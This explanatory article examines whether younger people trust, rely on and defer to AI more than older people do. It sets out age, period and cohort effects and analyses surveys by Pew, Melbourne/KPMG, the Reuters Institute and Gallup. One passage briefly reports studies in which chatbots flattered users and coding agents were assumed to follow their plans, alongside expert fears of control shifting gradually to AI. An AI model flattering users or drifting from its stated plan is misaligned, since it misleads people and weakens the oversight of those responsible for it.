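# Generational differences in trust, reliance and deference toward AI systems

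## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Generational differences in attitudes to AI are differences by age in how much people trust AI systems, how much they rely on them, and how readily they let a system's judgement replace their own. Interest in these differences grew after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public in late 2022. Much of that interest comes from a forecast that people who grow up with chatbots and companion apps (chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant) will trust and obey AI more than their elders do, and that human control of AI will weaken as this younger generation replaces them.

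Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described something like the start of this at a banking conference in July 2025. Altman said some young people tell ChatGPT everything about their lives and their friends and then do "whatever it says". He called this very common among the young but gave no figures (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). Rosalie Day, who co-founded a company that serves clinical research, looked further ahead, writing that "future generations may accept displacement by AI as their lot in life" (*Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, a collection of expert essays from the Imagining the Digital Future Center).

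Spelled out, the forecast is a chain of four premises:

1. Younger people defer to AI more than older people do.
2. The difference comes from when they were born, and it will last as they age.
3. They will replace older people soon enough to matter.
4. Their attitudes will weaken human oversight of AI.

The conclusion needs all four, and any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

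Young people may not defer to AI more than older people do. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) describes a survey by the firm Charter of 5,002 American desk workers who use AI in their jobs. About a third of managers and executives said they trusted AI over their own judgement on work decisions, against 16.3% of non-managers, and a co-leader of the research said the divides were sharper by career stage than by age. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026), from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that young American adults are the most likely age group to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Someone can expect AI to do harm and still believe what a chatbot says about a rash, so this finding doesn't refute the premise that young people defer more, but it does make that premise less obvious.

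The difference may also be real but temporary. Altman has compared ChatGPT with the smartphone, which children mastered at once while older people took about three years to learn the basics (Lake, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Gen Z and millennials are using ChatGPT*). If the comparison holds, the gap will close as older people catch up. Maggie Jackson, who writes on attention and uncertainty, argues in the Imagining the Digital Future Center collection that people commonly adopt any new technology unthinkingly in its first years and become more deliberate later. On that view, today's young users are early adopters and may not be fundamentally different from older people.

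A population takes decades to turn over, and ChatGPT is four years old. Even a lifelong generational difference could matter little if AI systems, laws and the opinions of people alive today all changed several times before the young became a majority.

Attitudes toward AI could plausibly affect human oversight of it, though the mechanism has no obvious connection with youth. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) brings together studies in which users preferred and trusted chatbots that flattered them, and others in which experienced professional developers supervising AI coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan. According to Government Technology, Janna Anderson, co-author of a report based on more than 160 expert essays, describes a fear among the experts that control will pass to AI gradually, until neither individuals nor organisations can easily challenge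 the change or even see it. That could happen to every age group at once. A person who follows a chatbot's advice at home may also still vote for strict regulation.

### Trust, reliance, deference and oversight

People use "trust", "reliance" and "deference" loosely, and the forecast is persuasive partly because of this. An example can make their meanings clearer. A woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure has a headache and asks a chatbot whether she can also take a common painkiller. The chatbot says she can.

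*Trust* is an attitude. Someone who asks a chatbot about taking a painkiller for a headache trusts the answer if she expects it to be good and is willing to accept the risk that it is wrong. *Reliance* is behaviour. She relies on the chatbot if she takes the painkiller because of what it told her. She can trust the answer without relying on it, for example if the headache passes and she never takes the painkiller.

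*Deference* goes further than reliance, because the user adopts the system's judgement in place of her own. She would be deferring if she half remembered a pharmacist's warning against this painkiller but dropped her own view because the chatbot said otherwise. Wanting the system to have the final say, in medicine or in government, is also deference. The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts letting an AI's output replace a person's own reasons with counting it as one reason among others, and defends the latter. A user who weighs the chatbot's answer against the pharmacist's warning and then sides with the chatbot has relied on it without giving up her own judgement, though from outside this looks the same as deference.

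*Overreliance* means following a system when it is wrong and the user could have known better. If the painkiller does interfere with her tablets, and she could have read this in the leaflet in the box, she has overrelied. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other information. *Oversight* is human checking and control of AI, and it happens at several levels. The woman exercises it when she reads the leaflet or rings the pharmacist, a clinic when a nurse reviews a chatbot's replies to patients, and a government when it requires tests before a company may offer medical advice by chatbot. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026), which draws on discussions among education experts, reports that they agreed no single form of oversight is sufficient. For the forecast, this means that oversight at other levels can survive lax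 checking by individuals.

A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers. Saving time and reducing workload are among the reasons that Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Batchelder notes that executives in the Charter survey were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use AI outputs they doubted. Necessity is another reason. Altman told the Federal Reserve audience that in much of the developing world, the alternative to a ChatGPT doctor is no doctor at all. The woman in the example may take the painkiller despite her misgivings if she lives a day's journey from a pharmacy.

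People can also have high trust in a system without deferring to it. Altman told the same audience that ChatGPT is a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that he would not want to entrust his medical fate to it without a human doctor involved. A survey that measured only trust would miss his refusal to defer.

Reliance is not an error in itself. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats patients' deference to clinicians as legitimate because of the clinicians' training and experience, and deference to calculators as legitimate because people understand well enough what a calculator does. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. To tell which has occurred, an experimenter has to know whether the advice was correct. It also helps to know what the person would have decided alone. If someone already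 thought the painkiller was safe and the chatbot agreed, their final answer doesn't show whether the chatbot influenced them. For this reason, participants in 20 of the 22 papers decided first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their decision.

So a finding that 20-year-olds follow AI advice more often than 70-year-olds would not by itself be worrying. If the advice was mostly right, the older group may be the one making mistakes by rejecting it.

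Ibrahim and colleagues grant that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are highly reliable and the lost skill is narrow. But chatbots affect writing, critical reasoning and judgement, which people also use to evaluate what a chatbot tells them. They distinguish overreliance, a failure on one occasion, from overdependence, a settled pattern of letting a system do what one could do oneself. A person could be right to rely on a chatbot many times and still become less able to notice when it is wrong. Altman expressed a similar worry at the banking conference. He thought a society that lives as AI tells it to would be in danger even if the advice were excellent.

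### Age, period and cohort effects

If young people do defer to AI more than older people, whether that matters in the long run depends on why. There are three kinds of explanation. An *age effect* is a difference due to stage of life, which people grow out of or into. A *period effect* is a change that affects people of all ages at about the same time. A *cohort effect* is a lasting difference between people born at different times. *Are Generational Categories Meaningful Distinctions for Workforce Management?* (2020), an expert committee review from the US National Academies, uses mobile phones to illustrate a period effect. Young adults are more likely to own one than young adults were twenty years earlier, but the same is true of other age groups.

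In a hypothetical 2026 survey, 60% of 20-year-olds and 30% of 70-year-olds say they trust AI. The share falls evenly with age, to 48% at age 40 and 42% at age 50. Pollsters then repeat the survey in 2056.

If the cause is age, today's 20-year-olds will trust AI less by the time they are 50, and a new set of trusting 20-year-olds will have taken their place. The country will trust AI about as much as before if its mix of ages stays the same. If the cause is cohort, people will keep the level of trust they reported in 2026, and the average will rise as the older, less trusting cohorts die.

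A change that affects everyone equally cannot open a gap between ages, so the period explanation must be that the 2026 survey took place partway through a general change, when the change had reached the young but not yet the old. On this account, as in Altman's smartphone story, everyone will have caught up by 2056.

| Cause of the gap in 2026 | Trust at age 20 in 2056 | At 50 (aged 20 in 2026) | At 70 (aged 40 in 2026) |
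|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| Cohort | Depends on people not yet born | 60% | 48% |
| Period, with the old catching up | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Following today's 20-year-olds through life would therefore not be enough to confirm the forecast. They would give the same answer at 50 whether the cause was a cohort effect or a period effect, and only answers from people who were already 40 in 2026 can distinguish the two. The forecast also requires a high value in the empty-looking cell of the table. A cohort effect doesn't guarantee that the next cohort will continue the trend, and children who watch their parents rely on chatbots might react against it.

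Period effects can also lower trust. The Watergate scandal reduced trust in government in all age groups, according to the Pew Research Center's explanation of how it studies generations, and an AI disaster might lower every figure in the table. Real data mix all three effects. Because age is the current year minus the year of birth, separating them always requires a further assumption, and a single survey cannot separate them at all.

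The National Academies committee knew of no evidence that any new technology changes one cohort more than it changes the whole society, though it noted that people commonly attribute generational differences to growing up with smartphones. The committee was writing about attitudes to work in 2020, before ChatGPT, and a chatbot that offers advice and companionship could differ from a phone in this respect. Still, a lasting cohort effect from chatbots would be something the committee did not find for earlier technologies.

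### Who has grown up with chatbots

ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. The oldest people who could have used it from their 13th birthday were born at the end of November 2009, so they have just turned 17 and will become adults in late 2027. Someone who turns 18 in December 2026 was almost 14 at the launch. Every adult who has answered a survey about AI therefore spent childhood and at least the beginning of adolescence without ChatGPT.

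Some versions of the forecast start earlier in childhood. A speaker in a Brookings Institution (2026) discussion called today's small children "the generation AI" and expected lifelong effects because attachment, language and curiosity form in the early years. A child born in the month of ChatGPT's release turns 18 in November 2040. Until then, nobody can observe how exposure to chatbots in early childhood affects adults. Studies of today's students and young workers show only how people respond to the technology when they first encountered it at school, at university or in a first job.

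The usual generation labels group together people who were very different ages when chatbots became popular. Generation Z generally means people born between 1997 and 2012, according to CNN (2023), so its members were between 9 and 25 years old when ChatGPT came out. Some had finished university, while others were still in primary school. An average over all of them is a poor measure of the effect of growing up with chatbots.

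Generational labels had critics before chatbots arrived. A National Academies committee found in *Categorizing Workers' Needs by Generation Such as Baby Boomers or Millennials* (2020) that most research on generations at work compared people of different ages at a single moment, often using convenience samples. The few better-designed studies showed pronounced period effects but little sign of generational differences in work values. The committee added that people of one generation are as likely to differ from each other as from people of another. The sociologist Philip Cohen wrote an open letter asking Pew to drop the labels, and more than 330 sociologists and demographers agreed.

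After a year-long review, the Pew Research Center announced in May 2023 that it would largely stop presenting its surveys through generations (Fortune, 2023). It said it would compare generations only when it had data on earlier cohorts at the same stage of life, and would use generational labels "sparingly". One of Pew's cautionary examples is relevant to the image of students who consult ChatGPT about everything. Surveys from the 1960s show that younger Americans supported the Vietnam War more than their elders did. They are popularly remembered as opposing it because the protests took place on college campuses, but most of them were not in college.

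Cox (2023) disagreed with the retreat from generational labels, replying to Cohen in *Are Generational Labels Meaningless?* that generational differences are becoming more important. That may be true, but the standard boundaries would still be in the wrong place for this question. The Pew Research Center mentions a more suitable alternative, which is to group people by how old they were when a technology arrived. In 2026, a pollster would count both a 29-year-old and a 14-year-old as Gen Z, but this method would separate them because one was about 25 when ChatGPT appeared and the other was about 10.

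## What different age groups say about AI in one-time surveys

Two large surveys, carried out about a year apart, seem to conflict on whether young people trust AI more than older people do. In one, adults under 35 were the most willing to trust AI, while in the other, adults under 30 were the most likely to expect it to do harm.

### The global survey: more trust among the young

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They ran the survey online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with a little over 1,000 people in each country, and matched most national samples to the population by age, gender and region. The consultancy KPMG helped fund the study, but the university team conducted it independently.

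Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to questions about one of four subjects: generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images), AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI in general. Every age group therefore rated about the same mix of systems, which makes the comparison between ages fairer, but only about a quarter of the answers are about generative AI. Respondents were more willing to trust medical AI (52%) than generative AI (44%).

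The researchers measured trust with seven questions. Some asked how willing people were to rely on what an AI system tells them, and others asked how willing they were to share personal information so that it could do something for them. People who scored at least "somewhat willing" counted as trusting. This is close to trust as defined earlier, but because of the questions about sharing information, someone who cares little about privacy could score higher than a more private person without trusting the AI's answers any more. A separate question asked how much people accepted or approved of the use of AI, and "high acceptance" means they answered "highly" or "completely".

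| Group | Willing to trust AI | High acceptance | Has had AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 51% | 42% | 56% |
| Aged 35–54 | 48% | 35% | 41% |
| Aged 55 and over | 38% | 24% | 20% |
| AI training | 60% | 50% | – |
| No AI training | 37% | 23% | – |
| High income | 69% | 61% | 70% |
| Middle income | 45% | 32% | 38% |
| Low income | 32% | 20% | 18% |
| University education | 52% | 40% | 50% |
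| No university education | 39% | 26% | 27% |

Trust in AI falls with age, but the groups overlap a great deal. Two people picked at random, one from the youngest group and one from the oldest, would give the same answer about half the time. In 32% of pairs, only the younger person would be willing to trust AI, and in 19%, only the older person would.

Trust is only three points lower among people aged 35–54 than among those aged 18–34, but it is another ten points lower among those 55 and over. Neither of the two older groups grew up with chatbots, so childhood exposure can't explain the ten-point gap between them. Contact with AI at work might explain it, since many people over 55 have retired.

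Trust in AI varies more with AI training and income than with age. It differs by 13 points between the youngest and oldest groups, 23 points between people with and without training, and 37 points between people with high and low incomes. The income figure is a little misleading because it compares two small groups at the extremes. Respondents placed their own household on a ten-step scale, and 72% fell in the middle group, whereas the age groups are much broader. Training is a fairer comparison with age, since about two in five respondents had some, even if only an informal course.

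Differences in training could account for much of the age gap. Among the youngest group, 56% have had training, compared with only 20% of the oldest. If 60% of people with training and 37% of people without it trusted AI at every age, trust would be 50% among the young and 42% among the old, a gap of eight points out of the thirteen that the researchers found. Eight is probably too high, because people with training are younger on average, and their age may explain part of the difference between 60% and 37%.

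It isn't clear whether age itself affects trust in AI. Perhaps young people trust AI because they have had training, which they received because they were students when universities began to teach the subject. Age would then affect trust only through training, and courses for older workers could narrow the gap long before generational replacement did. Or perhaps people who already like AI sign up for courses, in which case training is a result of trust. Gillespie and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions because each person answered all the questions on a single occasion.

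### The American survey: more pessimism among the young

From 17 to 23 February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what effect AI would have on society and on them personally over the next 20 years, McClain reports. One option was that the effect would be equally positive and negative, which between 23% and 32% of each age group chose.

| Age | Society: negative | Society: positive | Society: not sure | Self: negative | Self: positive | Self: not sure |
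|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 14% | 8% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 17% | 12% | 30% | 26% | 17% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 18% | 12% | 28% | 24% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 15% | 21% | 28% | 17% | 29% |

Adults under 30 were the most negative on both questions, but the oldest Americans were hardly more hopeful. Only 15% of them expected AI to be good for society, compared with 14% of adults under 30. The main difference is that many older people had no view, probably because they knew less about AI. In the same survey, 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over.

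The age pattern changes when people who were not sure are excluded. Among the rest, 52% of American adults under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 44% at 30–49, 43% at 50–64 and 44% at 65 and over. Pessimism about society is therefore higher among those under 30 but nearly the same across the older groups, rather than declining steadily with age. On personal effects, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrinks from nine points to about three (42% and 39%), and the middle-aged groups are the least negative, at 35% or 36%. Excluding the unsure assumes that they would divide like everyone else, which they might not.

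Some of the young people's pessimism may come from experience. When Pew asked chatbot users whether using chatbots helped or hurt their own creativity, about three in ten of those under 30 said that it hurt, compared with about one in eleven of those aged 65 and over. The age groups agreed more closely about the pace of development, with between 61% and 65% of every group saying that AI was advancing too quickly.

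### Why the two surveys seem to clash

One reason is that Gillespie and colleagues asked whether people would rely on an AI system, while Pew asked what AI would do to the country and to them. A student who thinks AI works well might, for that reason, expect it to take the job she hoped for.

There is good evidence that people judge AI's technical ability separately from its safety and ethics. In the Melbourne study, 65% of respondents thought AI systems could technically provide accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% thought them safe and ethical to use. Gillespie and colleagues also used a statistical model to test which beliefs were associated with trust. Confidence in laws and institutions had by far the strongest association (0.62, where zero means no association), followed by the expectation of benefits (0.23). Concern about risks had almost none (−0.08). Once the model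 accounted for their other beliefs, people who worried about AI were nearly as willing to trust it as people who didn't.

*Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025), published by Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reports on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. Half of those who had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine said they trusted them, and younger adults were slightly more likely to. In four of the six countries, more people expected generative AI to improve their own lives than to make them worse. In three of the six, including the US, clearly more people expected it to make society worse than to improve it.

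The difference between self and society does not fully explain the clash, because young Americans in Pew's survey were also the most negative about their own future. The difference between believing an answer and welcoming the technology seems to matter more. A European Commission survey from spring 2026 also suggests this. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the survey covered 18 member states and found that fear of losing jobs to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated people. In the Melbourne study, by contrast, trust in AI was higher among younger, richer and better educated people.

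Similar survey questions can produce very different results. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people surveyed across dozens of countries trusted news from AI chatbots, including 44% of those who used chatbots for news and 17% of those who didn't. Later that year, Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) reported that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers they got, based on the nine countries in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). The countries differ, which may explain some of the difference between 44% and 72%. But judging answers one has asked for and read is also different from judging news from chatbots as a category. The 28-point gap is about twice the size of the age gap in the Melbourne study.

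These figures also show how a difference in use can produce an age gap in trust. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of the youngest group used chatbots for news, against 5% of the oldest. If 44% of users and 17% of non-users trusted such news at every age, trust would still be about three points higher in the youngest group than in the oldest. The survey can't show whether people trust chatbots because they use them or use them because they trust them. Trust may not be the main reason people use them. Simon reports that 64% of people chose speed and ease as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

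#### How undecided people distort the comparison

The two surveys may conflict partly because they handled people with no opinion differently. Pew gave them a "not sure" option. The Melbourne study divided people into those willing to trust AI (46%), those unwilling (35%) and those who were neither (19%), so undecided people are probably in the last group. The study's percentages by age count only the willing.

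Older people with no opinion therefore make their age group look less trusting in the Melbourne study and less pessimistic in Pew's. Suppose, for example, that among both young and old people, half of those with an opinion would trust AI's answers and half expect AI to harm society, but 10% of the young and 30% of the old have no opinion. A survey would then find that 45% of the young and 35% of the old trust AI, and that the same percentages expect harm. The young would look both more trusting and more pessimistic, even though the opinions people held did not differ by age.

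The "not sure" answers explain only some of the gap. Excluding them reduced Pew's 13-point difference on society to eight points, so among Americans who gave a definite answer, the young are still more pessimistic. A similar correction for trust would require the number of people at each age who chose the middle category.

#### Countries, dates and samples

The Melbourne study is global and Pew's covers one country, so the difference might be geographical. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39% in advanced economies. Country figures ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria, with the US at 41%. The gap between age groups is small compared with these differences between countries.

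Emerging economies also have younger populations. If more of the under-35s than of the older respondents come from countries where trust in AI is higher, the young will look more trusting even if young and old agree within each country. This effect is probably modest. If people from emerging economies made up 45% of the youngest group and 30% of the oldest, and age made no difference within either type of economy, trust would be 47% among the young and 44% among the old, a much smaller gap than the actual one.

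The averages do not show whether the age gap differs between countries. Young Nigerians, for example, might trust AI much more than old Nigerians do, or exactly as much. But higher trust among the young is not limited to emerging economies. Simon and colleagues found a small gap in the same direction across six countries, five of which are advanced economies.

Young people are pessimistic about AI in Singapore as well as in the US. For *Young adults under 35 report lowest AI adoption* (2026), the Singaporean news site AsiaOne polled 1,347 people between 30 December 2025 and 10 February 2026, asking them to rate the effects of generative AI over the next ten years on a scale from −2 to +2. On individual thinking and reasoning, people under 35 gave an average of −0.75, while older people gave positive scores. On arts and culture, the under-35s averaged −0.94 and those aged 55 and over +0.41.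 Singapore is a useful comparison because it was one of the most trusting advanced economies in the Melbourne study. However, the under-35s in this poll were also the least likely to use generative AI, whereas in most other surveys the young use it most. This calls for caution, since the respondents may have been unrepresentative, although young Singaporeans may instead differ from young people elsewhere.

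Opinion may also have shifted between the two surveys, as it had before them. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43% by the end of 2024, and the share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. In the US, concern among young adults was still rising in August 2026, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026). Young people might give less trusting answers to the Melbourne questions today than they did two years ago. But trust and pessimism already existed side by side within the Melbourne study, where 68% of respondents felt optimistic about AI and 61% felt worried about it, so a change over time isn't needed to explain the combination.

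The last possible explanation is that the samples were unrepresentative. Simon and colleagues warn that online surveys miss people who are not online, who tend to be older, poorer and less educated, and that people who join survey panels are more educated than average. Gillespie and colleagues had trouble reaching people over 65 in eight countries. In Slovenia, for instance, this group made up 11% of the sample instead of 27%, and in China 10% instead of 17%. In the emerging economies, the samples contained too many university graduates.

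These sampling problems probably make the trust gap between young and old look smaller than it is, so they are unlikely to have created it. A 75-year-old who fills in online questionnaires is likely to be more comfortable with technology than one who never goes online, so the true level of trust among people over 55 may be below 38%.

Differences in the survey questions are the best supported of these explanations, and undecided older people add to the effect. Young adults can be somewhat more willing than older adults to believe what an AI system tells them and also more afraid of what AI will do to their lives.

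### What a single survey can show about generations

A single survey can show how age groups differed at the time if it includes more than one of them, but many widely reported polls don't. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports on 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, of whom 3% said they had lost a job because of AI and 24% knew someone who had been affected. Without the same figures for 50-year-olds, we can't tell whether these are high. Gallup's studies of Gen Z have the same limitation, although they are useful for tracking change over time.

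A survey that includes all ages can rule out some claims about how age groups differ. For example, Pew's results suggest that young Americans are not simply more enthusiastic about AI than older Americans, whatever the reasons for their views.

Neither survey can show whether the differences will last, because an age, cohort or period effect could produce the same answers. Young Americans might be pessimistic about AI because they are looking for their first proper job while employers are talking about automation (an age effect), because they have formed a lasting distrust of the technology (a cohort effect), or because they have so far heard more about it than older Americans (a period effect).

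Like the Gen Z label, the age groups are also too wide to isolate the effect of using chatbots at school. When ChatGPT came out, members of the youngest group were about 16 to 32 years old in the Melbourne study and about 14 to 26 in Pew's.

These age comparisons also do not measure deference, so they do not show whether a 20-year-old who disagreed with a chatbot would be more likely than a 70-year-old to accept its answer.

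To find out whether the 13-point gap in trust reflects generation rather than age, researchers would have to ask the same cohorts the same questions again. The most informative answers would come from people who were in their late forties and early fifties in 2024, when their age group's trust was 48%. If their trust fell towards 38% as they passed 55, while younger people's trust held steady, that would suggest an effect of age. If it stayed near 48%, the cohort explanation would look stronger, unless trust among people who were already over 55 in 2024 had risen to the same level.

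## Repeated surveys: separating age, period and cohort

Repeating a survey shows whether a gap between age groups lasts, but not necessarily why. A person's birth year and the survey year determine their age, so researchers can't compare people of different ages who share both.

### The identification problem

In the hypothetical 2026 survey described earlier, trust in AI fell evenly from 60% at age 20 to 30% at age 70. Either of these formulas would produce those percentages:

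- Ageing: trust = 72 − 0.6 × age
- Cohort and period: trust = 72 + 0.6 × year of birth − 0.6 × survey year

Both formulas give 48% for a 40-year-old in 2026, who was born in 1986, and they match for every other age and year. In the ageing formula, people lose trust as they get older and generations don't differ, whereas in the cohort-and-period formula, each generation is more trusting than the last but everyone loses a little trust each year. Because the two formulas always give the same results, even surveying the whole population every year for a century would not show which was true.

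Statisticians call this the identification problem. A regression on age, period and cohort has no unique solution, because an analyst can add any number to the age and cohort slopes, subtract it from the period slope, and fit the data exactly as well. Fosse and Winship (2019) point out in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that forecasts that extend every trend are the same whichever solution the analyst picks. The choice matters if a trend stops. If the yearly loss of trust in the example ended in 2026, the cohort-and-period formula would predict rising trust as older people died. The ageing formula has no yearly loss, so it would predict no change as long as the population's mix of ages stayed the same.

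This problem affects only straight-line trends. Researchers can still identify departures from a straight line, such as a sudden jump in one year or a hump among people born in one decade.

### Ways round the problem

The most common approach is to leave out age, period or cohort, which assumes that it has no effect. In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers instead assumed that two neighbouring groups had the same effect. Fosse and Winship mention a tuberculosis study that did this for ages 5–9 and 10–14. Even this small assumption forces all three slopes to take particular values. Models that equate different pairs of groups fit the data equally well, so a researcher can't tell from the fit that they have chosen a bad pair.

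More recent methods make the choice automatically. The intrinsic estimator picks the solution with the smallest effects overall among those that fit equally well. Its defenders recommend it as a general-purpose method with low sampling variance. But its estimates can change with the number of survey years or the choice of reference category, and the true effects need not be small.

Hierarchical models, which treat survey years and cohorts as random groupings of people, tend to push the cohort slope towards zero. Fosse and Winship found this in American data on party affiliation, trust in other people and vocabulary. Such a model would probably show no steady generational trend in surveys about AI, even if there were one.

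Fosse and Winship's method, set out in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (2019), assumes less and accepts a range of answers. It starts from two sums that researchers can estimate from repeated surveys. The age slope plus the period slope is the yearly change within a cohort. The cohort slope plus the period slope is the yearly change among people of a fixed age, such as successive sets of 20-year-olds.

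Suppose that, after 2026, each cohort in the hypothetical country gains 0.5 points of trust a year, and each year's 20-year-olds are 1.1 points more trusting than the previous year's. If growing older does not itself raise trust, the period effect must be at least 0.5 points a year. If later cohorts are no less trusting than earlier ones, it can be at most 1.1. The cohort effect then lies between 0 and 0.6 points a year. This range is wide, but it rules out generational differences as the whole explanation for the rise among 20-year-olds. It depends on the two assumptions, which readers can judge for themselves.

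Researchers can also try to measure the factors through which age, period or cohort has its effect. Age, for example, might affect opinions of AI through job-hunting, schooling and retirement. If these explained the entire age effect, an analyst could use them in place of age and the problem would disappear. But it is hard to be sure that no factor has been left out.

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, also cannot separate the effects of age and period. If a panel of 20-year-olds trusts AI less ten years later, the study shows only the combined effect of their getting older and the world changing. Panels do show which individuals changed their minds, whereas surveys that question different people each time can miss opposite changes that cancel out.

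### American concern about AI since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited in each age group that Park reports.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults | Gap, oldest minus youngest |
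|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 37 | 12 |
| December 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 38 | 16 |
| July–August 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 52 | 19 |
| August 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 51 | 20 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 9 |
| June 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 52 | 4 |

In August 2024, older people were 20 points more likely than younger people to be concerned, which looked like a large generation gap. Less than two years later, the gap had almost disappeared. The national average barely changed after 2023, even though concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50–64.

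*Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) suggests looking for age and cohort effects in political party identification by checking whether an age pattern stays in place or moves with people as they get older. The age pattern in concern about AI did neither between 2021 and 2026. If concern depended only on age, each age group would have given about the same answers in both years, and if it depended only on cohort, the 2021 pattern would have moved about five years up the age scale.

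The biggest change came between December 2022 and August 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, when concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Eight months is too short for aging, or for people entering and leaving age groups, to explain the rise, so this was a period effect.

Swiss opinion moved in a similar direction at around the same time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared a survey of 1,514 adults in early 2022 with one of 1,488 different adults in mid-2023. Both groups answered questions about seven kinds of decision that an organisation might make with AI. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share preferring that humans decide alone rose from 18% to 26%. The gaps that widened were those between men and women, between education levels and between language regions.

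The later rise in American concern is harder to classify, because it happened mainly among the young. Fosse and Winship note that almost all analysts who use age-period-cohort models assume that a period effect is the same at every age, and that dropping this assumption makes the identification problem worse. Pew's figures are most naturally described as a change that affected older adults first and continued longer among the young.

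### Could new adults have caused the rise among the young?

The 18–29 group was made up of partly different people in 2021 and 2026. Perhaps warier young adults replaced more relaxed ones, and nobody changed their mind. Pew's figures allow a rough test of this.

The group covers 12 birth years. After five years, seven of them are still in it: those who were 18–24 are now 23–29. Five birth years have left and five have entered. If the people who stayed had not changed, and had been as concerned in 2021 as those who later left, 31% of them would still be concerned. The share of newcomers needed to bring the whole group to 55% is then:

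(12 × 55 − 7 × 31) ÷ 5 = 89%

The surveys were in fact about 4.6 years apart, which raises the figure to 93%. No age group in any of the six surveys has gone above 61%, so 93% is not believable.

The calculation assumes that each birth year contains the same number of people, and it leaves out migration and deaths. It also assumes that those who left the group were typical of it. But even if none of those who left had been concerned in 2021, concern among those who stayed would have been about 51%, and 62% of the newcomers would have to be concerned.

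Allowing for sampling error doesn't make the idea plausible either. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points for the full June 2026 sample of 3,488 people and 2.8 points for a subgroup of about 1,500, but none for age groups. If about 400 respondents were under 30, their margin would be five or six points, so the 8-point rise in the last year is uncertain and the remaining 4-point gap between young and old could be due to chance. A margin of that size matters much less for the 24-point rise since 2021. If the true figures were 36% and 50%, for example, the newcomers would still need to reach 72%.

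Pew also worded the question differently in 2021, describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech. Starting the comparison in December 2022 avoids this difference and makes the result stronger. Concern among the under-30s rises from 29% to 55% in three and a half years. If nobody had changed their mind, 117% of the newcomers would have to be concerned, which is impossible. For newcomers to account for even half of the rise, 73% of them would have to be concerned.

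Most of the increase therefore almost certainly came from people who were already adults and changed their minds. The newcomers may also have changed their minds as teenagers, when they were too young for Pew's survey.

There is even less doubt about older adults, because everyone aged 30 or over in June 2026 was already an adult in November 2021. If nobody had changed their mind, about 33% of 30- to 49-year-olds would have been concerned in 2026, but the actual figure was 51%.

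### The same birth years, one year apart

Gallup, working with the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures, surveyed Americans aged 13 to 28 in March 2025 and Americans aged 14 to 29 about a year later. The two surveys cover nearly the same birth years, so a change between them can't be due to new people joining the generation. The table combines results from *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* (3,465 respondents) and *The AI Paradox* (2026; 1,572 respondents).

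| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes them excited | 36% | 22% |
| AI makes them hopeful | 27% | 18% |
| AI makes them angry | 22% | 31% |
| AI makes them anxious | 41% | 42% |
| Use AI at least weekly | 47% | 51% |
| AI can help them work faster | 66% | 56% |
| Workers: AI's risks at work outweigh its benefits | 36% | 48% |
| Workers: most trust work done without AI | 64% | 69% |
| Workers: most trust work done with AI's help | 33% | 28% |

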